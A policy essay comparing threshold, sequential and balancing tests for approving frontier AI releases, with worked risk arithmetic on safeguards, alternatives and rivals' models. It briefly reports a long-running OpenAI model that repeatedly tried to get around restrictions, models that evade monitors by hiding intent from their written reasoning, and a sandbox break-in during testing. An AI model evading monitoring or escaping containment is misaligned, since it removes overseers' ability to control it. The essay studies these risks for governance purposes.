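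Collman and colleagues also argue that a developer facing a capable opponent cannot rely on averages. Covering 99% of the ways into a system may give very little protection if the attacker finds the other 1%. This is a more extreme version of the problem with the 20 skilled attempts, and it suggests that developers should estimate failure rates separately for their most capable attackers and base the decision on those rates.

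Their most difficult objection concerns dangers that nobody has listed. Layer of protection analysis doesn't help with these, because it starts from an accident that engineers have already thought of. Collman and colleagues note that the oil industry investigates near misses partly to find risks missing from its records. AI developers can do this too, as OpenAI's August report shows, but investigating near misses only helps with dangers that give some warning before they do irreversible harm.

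The case for layers is strong even on pessimistic assumptions. In the example, the classifier alone would let through 10 attempts a year, while three layers with a shared weakness would let through about 1.2. The developer should want all three layers, but should not claim that they would let through only 0.2. Much of the criticism of layered protection is about how much the layers should lower the estimated risk, and a developer could accept that criticism and still keep every safeguard.

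In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this position on monitoring, welcoming it as one layer but not accepting it as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around restrictions. He was writing about the long-running model that OpenAI had temporarily withdrawn from its staff. After adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the misses were all judged low in severity. Mowshowitz argued that each round of patches might hide the underlying problem while the models got better at avoiding detection.

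If he is right, approvers should give monitoring credit for the model that OpenAI tested and much less for its successors. That seems right, because a good replay result can support continued use of the current model under current conditions but is poor evidence that monitoring will still work two generations later.

### When credit should lapse

Engineers have a simple formula for how a safeguard's credit depends on how often they test it. If a device fails unnoticed at a constant rate of λ times a year, and they test and repair it every *T* years, its average probability of failure on demand is about λ*T*/2. For a valve that sticks on average once in 50 years, that probability is about 0.01 with yearly tests and close to 0.1 with a test every ten years.

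A misuse filter would lose credit much faster. Suppose attackers find a reliable way past it about twice a year, and the developer notices and repairs this only at its next test. With a test every six months, attackers would have a working bypass about 37% of the time on average. (The shorter formula gives 50%, but it is accurate only when failures between tests are rare.) With weekly tests, they would have one about 2% of the time. If the filter stopped 95 out of 100 attackers on the day of the test, a decision-maker could conclude very little from that result without knowing the testing schedule.

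Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports for its most capable models. That may be often enough for a description of a model's abilities, but it would be too slow for a filter under constant attack unless the developer also ran frequent tests between reviews.

Some changes should end a safeguard's credit immediately, however recently it was tested, and the clearest case is a new capability. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer includes buffers for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training using over 10% of the original computing power. Once the model exceeds these buffers, the developer must write a new safety case. The model may also become harder to monitor. OpenAI notes that monitors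 can more easily catch a model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning than one that does not.

For the same reason, a developer should test containment against the current model. A sandbox that has passed tests only against an older model should lower the estimated risk only for that model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in which OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking its sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run in progress.

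New tools can have the same effect as a new model. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued after the July incident that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, even though a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He thinks each newly acquired capability should prompt a new review of what the model can do, which tools it can use, and whether it should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). For an agent that works for days, the credit given to a safeguard might therefore have to lapse in the middle of a task.

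Adding new users changes both the number of attempts and the safeguard layers each attempt must get past. Suppose the developer in the example opens its model to anyone with an account, and capable attempts rise from 200 to 2,000 a year. Vetting no longer protects the model, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.015. The expected number of successes rises from 1.2 to about 30 a year, even though the classifier and the monitoring work as well as before.

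*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases that concentrate on the moment of deployment, because engineers in other industries keep the safety case up to date from the start of design until they retire the system. Evidence from live use can help them update the case, provided somebody has decided in advance what would count against the safeguard.

A developer doesn't always have to withdraw the model when a safeguard's credit lapses. It can set that safeguard's failure probability to 1 and recalculate the risk. If the classifier in the original example lost its credit, vetting and monitoring would still hold the expected number of successes to about 5 a year. A developer with a limit of 10 could keep the service running while it retested the classifier, but one with a limit of 2 would have to restrict access until the results came in.

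## What counts as a lower-risk alternative to a deployment?

The decision-maker can take the first step of a sequential test without these failure rates, but needs a list of other ways to meet the same need and an estimate of how much harm each could do without safeguards. English planners can start from a flood map, but an AI developer has to draw up its own list, and its length depends heavily on how the need is described.

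### Six candidates

Suppose a developer wants to offer anyone with an account a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Engineers could use it to repair their own systems, but attackers could use it to break into other people's. The developer has at least six other options.

| Option | Which risk falls? | What benefit is lost? | Would it "help defenders fix software"? | Would it "sell the strongest general assistant"? |
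|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the older model | Any harm that needs the new abilities | The improvement over the older model | Yes, if it finds the flaws that matter | No |
| Release a less capable version | Harm that needs the strongest abilities | The hardest tasks in every field | Perhaps | No |
| Remove tools or domains | Harm that depends on the missing tool or knowledge | Legitimate work that needs it | Yes, if the model can still work on code | No |
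| Limit access to vetted users | Misuse by people outside the group | Everyone else's use | Yes, for defenders in the group | Only if a few customers are enough |
| Keep the model internal | Misuse by customers | Direct use by outsiders | Partly, if staff find flaws and send out repairs | No |
| Wait | All harm from the release during the delay | All benefits during the delay | Only if the repairs can wait | Only if the delay is short |

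An older model has less inherent risk, but it may be easier to trick. Suppose an older model could help 40 attackers a year without protection, and its dated filter stops half of them. Its residual risk is 20 attackers a year. A new model could help 100, but its filter stops 95, so its residual risk is 5. A sequential test would still rank the older model first, so the decision-maker should check the residual risk of whichever option ranks first.

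Removing tools works best when the developer controls everything the model can reach. A model without internet access can describe an attack but can't carry it out. But customers who build their own software around the model can often connect it to other tools. Knowledge stays removed longer if the developer left it out of the training data. If the model still has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the refusal is a safeguard, which the decision-maker should ignore at this step.

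Keeping a model internal trades some risks for others. Customers can't misuse it, but the Hugging Face break-in began during one of OpenAI's own tests, and employees may give a model access to systems that customers can't reach.

### Describing the need

Most of the alternatives could meet the goal "help defenders fix software", but almost none could meet the goal "sell the strongest general assistant", because "strongest" excludes older and smaller models, "general" excludes models with missing domains, and "sell" excludes internal use. The second goal rules out so many alternatives because it describes the product the developer already wants to release.

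A more useful description would name the users, their task and how well they need to do it. Suppose the new model finds 90 of 100 known flaws in a test and the older one finds 70. The older model meets the need if defenders require 60, but not if they require 85. Somebody should choose the required number before seeing the results, because otherwise the developer could set it just above the older model's score.

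The description can also be too broad. A company could "make software safer" by hiring more engineers, and a reviewer who accepted that as an alternative could block almost any model. An alternative should therefore serve the intended users about as well as the proposed release.

The AI developer has to do much of the search for alternatives, since it knows which smaller versions it could offer and what they would cost. But it shouldn't have the final say on what need the deployment serves. At Feniton, a planning inspector could reject the housing developer's narrow account of what its scheme was for. Under the AI policies described earlier, nobody has that job. The AI developer could reasonably draft the description of the need and the list of alternatives, and a reviewer with no stake in the release could then settle the wording and add options. The reviewer should also consult some of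 the intended users, because a hospital's security staff may know better than the developer whether last year's model is good enough.

The developer's own position can easily become part of the need. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires the company, in some cases, to analyse the benefits of keeping its existing models or of "advancing frontier capabilities". That analysis can include Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. These benefits may be real, and a balancing test could weigh them. But if a sequential test defined the need as keeping Anthropic at the frontier, no older or smaller model could meet it.

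It is harder to decide whether other companies' models should count. In English planning, an applicant must consider "reasonably available" sites that it does not own. By the same logic, a new model would fail the first step if a rival already sold a less dangerous one that fixed software equally well. Developers could fairly object that this rule would protect whichever company arrived first, and a regulator might therefore limit the search to the developer's own options. But a developer that cites rivals' models to show that its release adds little risk can't consistently ignore them when assessing how much benefit the release adds.

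### Whether waiting always counts

If waiting always counted as an alternative, no release could pass the sequential test, because the developer could always wait a little longer. Planners avoid this problem by counting another site as an alternative only if there is a reasonable prospect of developing it at the same time as the proposed one.

Waiting also lowers the risk only during the delay, unless something changes in the meantime. If a model would help 100 attackers a year without protection, a six-week delay prevents it from helping about 12 of them, or 0.6 if the filter works as claimed. The developer may use the time to build a better filter, but a sequential test would credit that only in its second step. Defenders may also repair the flaws that the model can find, so that attackers could do less even with an unfiltered copy.

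Waiting should count as an alternative only if the developer can say what will make the release less dangerous and roughly when, and if the people who need it can wait that long. A hospital that is already under attack, for example, can't wait six weeks for help.

Developers sometimes delay models for safety reasons. OpenAI reports pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A threshold test requires such a delay when safeguards fall short. A sequential test would have required OpenAI to consider a delay even if its safeguards had been good enough.

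### Limited access as an alternative or a safeguard

The table treats limited access as an alternative, but vetting users is also a safeguard. The choice of label can reverse the verdict.

Suppose the developer could offer its model only to approved defenders. Without a filter, this restricted release would still help 8 attackers a year, who would get access through stolen accounts or jobs at approved organisations. A general release would help 100 attackers a year without a filter and 5 with one.

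If limited access counts as an alternative, the decision-maker compares its risk of 8 with the general release's 100. If the approved defenders are the people who need the model, the general release fails before anyone considers its filter. If limited access counts as a safeguard, the decision-maker must ignore it in the first step. Both releases then have an inherent risk of 100, so neither is a lower-risk alternative to the other. The general release goes on to the second step and, if the limit is 10, passes with a residual risk of 5.

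Under a threshold test, it makes no difference whether a restriction is called a safeguard or an alternative deployment, as long as it is counted only once. This may be why OpenAI can count trusted access as a safeguard in its 2025 framework, even though its "alternative deployment conditions" could include limiting deployment to a smaller group of customers.

A sequential test needs a rule for telling alternatives from safeguards. The government's reasoning about flood walls suggests asking what would happen if the developer stopped maintaining the restriction. If access is limited to a closed list and staff stop reviewing applications, nobody new gets in. Using a closed list is therefore close to choosing a safer field, and it should count as an alternative. If anyone can sign up and an automated check turns suspicious people away, switching off the check lets everybody in. The check is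 more like a flood wall, so it should count as a safeguard.

The distinction isn't perfect, because even a closed list depends on a login system. The estimate for the limited release should include attackers who get past the login, as the figure of 8 does. The decision-maker also can't credit the vetting again in the second step. They could credit a filter, which would reduce the figure to 0.4 if it worked as well against these attackers as against others. But people who can steal an approved account may be better than most at evading a filter.

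Developers often relax other safeguards for vetted users, which complicates the comparison. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed to judge these users by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use was. Its policy at the time required general-access systems under its ASL-3 standard to pass intensive adversarial testing, but relied on access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users.

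If the approved defenders in the example get the model without a filter, 8 attackers succeed, compared with 5 under the filtered general release. The sequential test would favor the limited release despite its higher residual risk, because it relies less on the filter. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the filter works. If it stops fewer than 92 out of 100 attackers, the limited release is safer.

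### When a rival has already released a similar model

Rivals' models can also affect how much risk a developer accepts. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 attackers could get equally good help from a rival, so the new model's marginal risk came only from the other 40. A developer might ask why it should meet a strict standard when most attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

A baseline of this kind can move over time or stay fixed. OpenAI's 2026 framework uses a fixed one for the middle tier of biological and chemical risk. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A rival's new chatbot therefore can't make OpenAI's model look less capable.

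But rivals can affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

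Suppose 100 attackers try the rival's model. Its filter stops 20, and another 20 need something the model can't do, so 40 can't get what they need from the rival. OpenAI could satisfy the last condition with a filter that stops 30% of attackers. But if OpenAI weakened its filter from stopping 95% of attackers to stopping 30%, the number of those 40 who succeeded would rise from 2 to 28. That should fail the condition on overall risk, although OpenAI makes this judgment itself and doesn't define "meaningfully".

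Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. The framework also has the Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and this provision may deserve as much attention. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly, so rivals' models could influence an ordinary approval without outsiders learning of it. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and may change both provisions.

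### Anthropic's rules on competitors

Anthropic has given competitors' behaviour a larger role over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer pushing the world towards imminent catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that readers could easily have thought the earlier commitments more binding than they were.

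Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies going further on the grounds that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to keeping at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research, its commitment to delay depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong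 evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has close competitors and one of them is careless, which is probably the situation where outsiders would most want a firm rule. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delay a release in the meantime. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases these commitments don't cover.

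Anthropic has separate rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk. Its Risk Reports must still estimate the absolute risk that remains after its own safeguards. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
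- what benefits come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it too. This check is useful because executives who want to release a model can't rely mainly on a rival's conduct without persuading others. But people inside the company decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role.

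### Small additions and a large total

The argument for considering marginal risk, and not only absolute risk, is that a refusal may achieve very little. If all 100 attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model would stop none of them, and engineers who would have used it to repair their systems would have to do without it.

A problem arises when every developer reasons the same way. Suppose ten companies offer similar models, and 100 attackers a year each try all ten. Each model's safeguards fail against a given attacker with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The probability that at least one model helps is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so about 97 of the 100 attackers succeed. But a single model adds a successful attacker only when it helps someone whom the other nine models' safeguards stopped, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 1.2%. Each company can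 therefore truthfully say that its model adds about one successful attacker a year.

If one company improves its safeguards until they fail only 1% of the time, about 96 attackers still succeed, but if all ten companies do, only about 10 succeed. Companies that reason marginally can each judge accurately what they would achieve alone, yet together they end up with a result none of them would choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises this concern about real policies, warning that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

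OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival is a partial answer. If two companies each had to be stricter than the other, they could not take turns lowering their standards. But a third company with no such rule could keep weakening its safeguards, and the other two could weaken theirs too while staying slightly stricter than the third. Preventing this would then depend on the condition on overall risk.

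The timing of the comparison also matters. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that the rival has already acted. Anthropic's second version required only that a rival be about to pass a threshold, so two companies with that rule could each have used the other's expected model to justify its own.

Anthropic replies that one company can't solve a collective problem by holding back. The example supports this for direct effects, since one company's improvement prevents about one attack in 97. But holding back can also influence others. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have prompted collective action. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would really have paused and thought that keeping the pledge with its escape clause would have given the company a reason to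 claim its marginal risk was small when it wasn't. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

In practice, a developer can rarely measure a rival's safeguards well. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. An estimate of marginal risk therefore includes uncertainty about the rival's filter as well as the developer's own.

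The marginal argument justifies releasing a model better than it justifies weakening its safeguards. If rivals already offer the same help, withholding the model may deprive legitimate users of a great deal and prevent little harm. Keeping a good filter on it usually burdens those users much less, and as the example of the ten companies shows, the filter becomes far more valuable if other developers keep theirs too. A developer could reasonably cite its rivals when deciding whether to release a model, but hold its safeguards to the standard it would apply if it had no rivals. The developer also still needs to look for lower-risk alternatives after a rival releases its model to everyone. If limiting access to a closed list of defenders would have got the software fixed before the rival's release, it would still do so afterward.

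## When do sequential and balancing tests reach different verdicts?

Even after a decision-maker has estimates for each alternative, the choice of test can determine which one goes ahead. An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ, and how wrong the claims about safeguards have to be before a balancing test leads to the wrong option.

### Three ways to release one model

Suppose a developer could release a new model to anyone with an account, offer it only to a closed list of vetted users, or release a reduced version without its most dangerous abilities. In all three cases the model stays on the developer's machines. The table gives yearly harm and benefit in the same units, so one unit of benefit offsets one unit of harm.

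| Option | Inherent risk | Share that safeguards stop | Residual risk | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Vetted users | 100 | 95% | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Reduced model | 20 | 80% | 4 | 50 | 46 |

Under a balancing test, open release wins easily. Under a threshold test with a limit of 12, all three options pass and the developer can choose between them, so it will probably choose open release too. Under a sequential test, the decision-maker ignores the safeguards at first and compares 1,000, 100 and 20. If the reduced model meets the need, the other two options fail, and the reduced model goes ahead as long as its residual risk of 4 is acceptable. (The closed list counts as an alternative here, not as a safeguard.)

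Compared with open release, the reduced model avoids 6 units of harm a year but gives up 50 units of benefit. If these figures are right, the sequential test causes a net loss of 44 units a year. Anyone defending the test must therefore argue that the figures are wrong or leave something out.

### If the safeguards leak more than claimed

The figures in the safeguards column seem the most likely to be wrong. Suppose every safeguard lets through *k* times as much harm as the developer claims, until it stops nothing. At *k* = 2, the filter on the open release lets through 2% instead of 1%, and the residual risk is 20. By *k* = 5, the reduced model's weaker safeguards let through all 20 units of harm, so its residual risk can't rise any further.

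| Leakage compared with the claim (*k*) | Open release, net | Vetted users, net | Reduced model, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 55 | 46 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 42 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| 7 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 (every safeguard fails) | −900 | −40 | 30 |

Open release stays best until *k* reaches 7. Even if the filter let through six times as much as the developer claimed, a balancing test based on those claims would still have led to the right choice. If the open release's filter leaks more than claimed but the reduced model's safeguards work as promised, open release stops being best at *k* = 5.4. This case may be more realistic, since a model that anyone can use gives more people a reason to attack its filter.

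A threshold test is much more sensitive to the same error. Open release exceeds the limit of 12 once *k* passes 1.2. At *k* = 4 the residual risks are 40, 20 and 16, so no option could go ahead, although each would still do more good than harm.

In practice nobody knows *k*. Suppose it is either 1 or 10. The reduced model is worth 44 units less than open release if the safeguards work as claimed, and 30 units more if they leak ten times as much. It therefore has the higher expected value only if the probability of *k* = 10 is more than 44/(44 + 30), or about 59%. Even a strong sceptic who sees a one-in-three chance that the developer has understated the leakage tenfold should prefer open release, so ordinary doubt about safeguards doesn't by itself justify the sequential order.

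### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

If the bad case is total failure, a small probability of it is enough to change the verdict. Suppose *k* is either 1 or 100. Vetted access then ranks above open release once the probability of total failure passes about 4%, and the reduced model ranks above both at about 11%. Both probabilities are plausible because safeguards can share weaknesses.

A balancing test that included a 5% chance of total failure would also reject open release, so this still isn't quite an argument for a sequential test. The sequential order helps when the decision-maker can't estimate that chance, as with England's flood walls, or would be tempted to leave it out.

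Some harms also deserve more weight than they get in a yearly count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, generally a critic of precaution, defends two limited forms of it in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also argues that they should take special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of such losses.

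In the example, suppose the harm at *k* = 10 is permanent and each unit of it counts triple. The reduced model is then better once the probability of *k* = 10 passes about 19%, rather than 59%. Now suppose instead that the harm is ordinary, and that the developer notices the leak after a tenth of a year and moves everyone to the reduced model. A bad year then yields 27 units, only 3 fewer than starting with the reduced model, and the break-even probability rises to about 94%. So the sequential order is usually the worse choice for a model that the developer can withdraw quickly, provided the harm done before the withdrawal isn't permanent.

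Regulators elsewhere already give large accidents extra weight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A rule that limited only expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely.

This weighting fails when the harm is infinite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that if a deployment carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so all three options would look equally bad and a balancing test couldn't choose between them. A limit on the probability of the catastrophe avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to put a value on the harm.

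### When the applicant supplies the numbers

A filter may leak more or less than the developer expects. Bias, however, pushes risk estimates down, because a developer that wants approval has a reason to understate its risks. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimates to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

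If the decision-maker knows roughly how large the bias is, they can correct for it. For example, tripling every claimed leak would give net benefits of 70, 45 and 38, and open release would still have the highest. Bias of unknown size is harder to correct, especially if developers learn to expect the correction and lower their claims to compensate.

A sequential test makes this kind of manipulation harder. The developer would have to understate the inherent risk of open release by a factor of more than 50 to hide the reduced model's advantage in the first step. It could mislead a balancing test by understating the leakage by a factor of only a little over 7, or by inflating the benefits. If everyone knows that the safeguards leak ten times as much as claimed, overstating the benefit of open release by just over 30% is enough to make open release rank first again.

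But there are remedies for bias other than a sequential test. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require more outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps and having a different person estimate each one. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. None of them would know which estimate would get the model approved. If such checks work, the decision-maker can use a balancing test without losing the 44 units.

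### Cheap alternatives

The net benefit lost by following the sequential order depends on how much benefit the lower-risk option gives up. Suppose the reduced model had a benefit of 90 instead of 50, because few customers used the missing abilities. Its net benefit would be 86, only 4 less than open release. The reduced model would then be the better choice if the probability of *k* = 10 were above about 5%, or if the safeguards were certain to leak 1.7 times as much as claimed.

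If the reduced model's benefit were above 94, a balancing test would choose it without a sequential test, but only if someone had listed it as an option. A sequential test is therefore not necessarily redundant where it sacrifices little net benefit. If the developer proposes only open release, the decision-maker compares a net benefit of 90 with zero and approves. They would also approve at *k* = 9, when open release is worth 10 units and the unlisted reduced model is worth 30.

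### Alternatives assessment

In *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies* (1993), the botanist Mary O'Brien attacked environmental regulation mainly for this omission. She had spent about ten years working on alternatives to toxic chemicals such as pesticides. She argued that risk assessors existed to work out "how much damage people will be permitted to do", and largely ignored how little damage people could do.

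One of O'Brien's examples was the Limits of Acceptable Change Committee, a citizens' group that met for a year and a half to advise on the Snake River in Hells Canyon, on the border of Oregon and Idaho. She objected to the kind of question such a committee asks, like how many more jet boats the river could stand. Similarly, assessors of paper mills asked whether people and fish would survive the chlorine used to whiten cardboard, when they could have asked whether cardboard had to be white.

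O'Brien wanted to replace risk assessment with "alternatives assessment". According to the publisher's synopsis of her later book, she starts from the premise that damage to health or the environment is unacceptable if there are reasonable alternatives. On that premise, open release is wrong even if its filter works as claimed, because the developer could have avoided 6 of its 10 units of harm. She also denied that anyone can decide what risk is acceptable for somebody else. This is a serious problem for a balancing test of AI, since the engineers who gain from a model are mostly not the people whose hospital records an attacker uses it to steal.

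She also complains that assessors study one chemical at a time, although people are exposed to mixtures, and that they treat a lack of data about other kinds of damage as a finding of safety. The first criticism also applies to an AI developer that tests its model alone when attackers can combine several models.

*Making Good Decisions*, from RACHEL's, the American environmental newsletter that reprinted O'Brien's essay, also makes a democratic argument, which is that risk assessment excludes most people from the decision because it is so mathematical. Many users could judge whether a reduced model would meet their needs, while few outsiders could say whether a classifier stops 99% or 93% of attacks.

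The newsletter's preferred model was the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires US federal agencies to examine reasonable alternatives before certain decisions. The law doesn't require them to choose the least damaging alternative, so it supports only part of O'Brien's case. Much of her argument supports requiring a list of alternatives, which a balancing test can also do. Ranking that list by inherent risk is justified only if avoidable harm is wrong even when the burden of avoiding it far exceeds the benefit, or if one of the special conditions above holds.

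### Risks on every side

O'Brien's critics reply that avoiding a risk can create others. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticizes the strong form of that principle, which requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. He argues that the principle gives no direction, since "risks are on all sides of social situations" and doing nothing is risky too. The principle appears to work only when people ignore some of the risks.

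He traces this to habits of thought. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm from a new technology and overlook the good it would have done. They think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. They also neglect the wider effects of a regulation.

A sequential test can't paralyse a decision-maker, because it always ranks one option first, but it is narrow in the way Sunstein describes. In the first step, the decision-maker compares inherent risks of 1,000 and 20, and considers benefits only to decide whether the reduced model meets the need. Suppose that 20 of the 50 units of lost benefit are break-ins that engineers would have prevented with the full model. Choosing the reduced model then avoids 6 units of harm from misuse but allows 20 units of harm from unrepaired flaws. At *k* = 10, it would avoid 80 units of harm from misuse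 and still allow the same 20.

Graham and Wiener, in *Risk versus Risk*, collected cases of this kind with colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. In some, a ban on a dangerous chemical led to the use of a riskier substitute, and in others, controls on air pollution produced hazardous solid waste. The AI equivalent would be customers leaving the reduced model because they dislike it and moving to a rival's model with no filter. The decision-maker should count the harm from that move against the reduced model, even though the developer doesn't cause that harm.

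A supporter of the sequential test can partly answer the objection about lost benefits by including safety work in the description of the need. If people doing this work need the full model to repair dangerous flaws, the reduced model isn't an alternative, and the decision-maker moves on to vetted access. But the test still leaves out benefits to people whose needs aren't in the description, such as teachers or chemists who would have gained from open release. If there are enough of them, the objection succeeds.

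*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes the usual dilemma for precaution. Weak versions of the principle are trivial, since nobody thinks we need certainty before taking care, and strong versions forbid the precautions themselves. A sequential test can escape this dilemma by specifying the risk it guards against. Sunstein (2005) denies in *Laws of Fear* that there is any "general" precautionary principle, but a rule that puts the least dangerous model first only where a failure could cause mass deaths is not a general principle.

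### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may stop reducing a risk only once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which puts the law between O'Brien's position and that of her critics. Koessler and colleagues trace the framework to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and describe its later use in nuclear power, aerospace and shipping. Many industries add an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce.

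In the example, moving from open release to vetted users removes 5 units of residual risk and gives up 40 units of benefit, a ratio of 8 to 1. Moving from there to the reduced model removes 1 more unit of risk and gives up 10 more units of benefit, a ratio of 10 to 1. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than 3 to 1, the developer can choose open release. If it means more than 9 to 1, the developer must restrict the model to vetted users but can stop there. If it means more than 12 to 1, the developer must go on to the reduced model. A balancing test is the same rule with a threshold of 1 to 1.

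ALARP gives extra weight to safety without ignoring the cost, and it counts the safeguards throughout. But the verdict depends on the ratio, which the principle doesn't supply. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. The UK's nuclear regulator accepts some of the vagueness. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, it relies less on numerical limits than its American and French counterparts and judges each plant individually, using a safety case that must justify the operator's decision to do no more to reduce risk.

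That may suit a regulator with a few dozen sites, expert inspectors and the power to refuse a licence. An AI developer applying ALARP to itself would choose the ratio, estimate both sides of it and judge whether it had done enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how the party that owns a risk might deploy a system because reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. Without an outside check, a developer could use that reasoning to justify almost any release.

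### The case for a fixed limit

A company applying a threshold test considers neither benefits nor alternatives, but Koessler and colleagues point out that benefits should count when somebody sets the limit. For example, society might accept a higher limit for a technology that cures diseases than for one that writes advertisements.

Regulators can consider alternatives when they set a risk limit. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity, when they set their safety goals in the 1980s, and they didn't have to repeat the comparison for every reactor. An AI regulator could set a lower risk limit for a use that older models already serve well, so that each developer wouldn't have to search for alternatives separately.

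Fixing the limit beforehand also stops a company from fitting it to the results. Once a limit of 12 is published, the company can't decide that 20 is acceptable. However, it then has a reason to skew its estimate to fall below 12.

The limit is hard to justify. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They note that many regulators seem to have simply copied someone else's figure. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk by weighing the technology's benefits against its harm, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI developers mostly set the level themselves and also show that they meet it.

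A limit also needs to specify which risks it covers. American regulators once capped each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) at 30 in a million, then replaced these caps with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator set a limit of 12 for cyberattacks and another of 12 for biological weapons, a model with a residual risk of 10 in each would pass, but its total risk of 20 would exceed a single limit of 12 covering both.

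Because estimates of AI risk are so poor, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them for now. Risk thresholds would mainly help set capability thresholds, since developers can measure what a model can do more reliably than how much harm will follow. The example supports this caution, because a developer would have to know its filter's leakage to within 20% to be sure that open release was under the limit of 12, and no test described so far is nearly that precise.

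### False precision, gaming and delay

A balancing test doesn't need exact numbers to give the right answer. In the example, it needed the leakage only to within a factor of seven. This bears on the common objection that balancing presents guesses as precise figures. Real figures would be less exact than the example's 10, 5 and 4, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms nobody can quantify. The sequential test also relies on numbers, because someone has to estimate inherent risks and decide whether the reduced model is good enough. Its ranking would stay the same even if the ratio between any two options were off by almost a factor of five.

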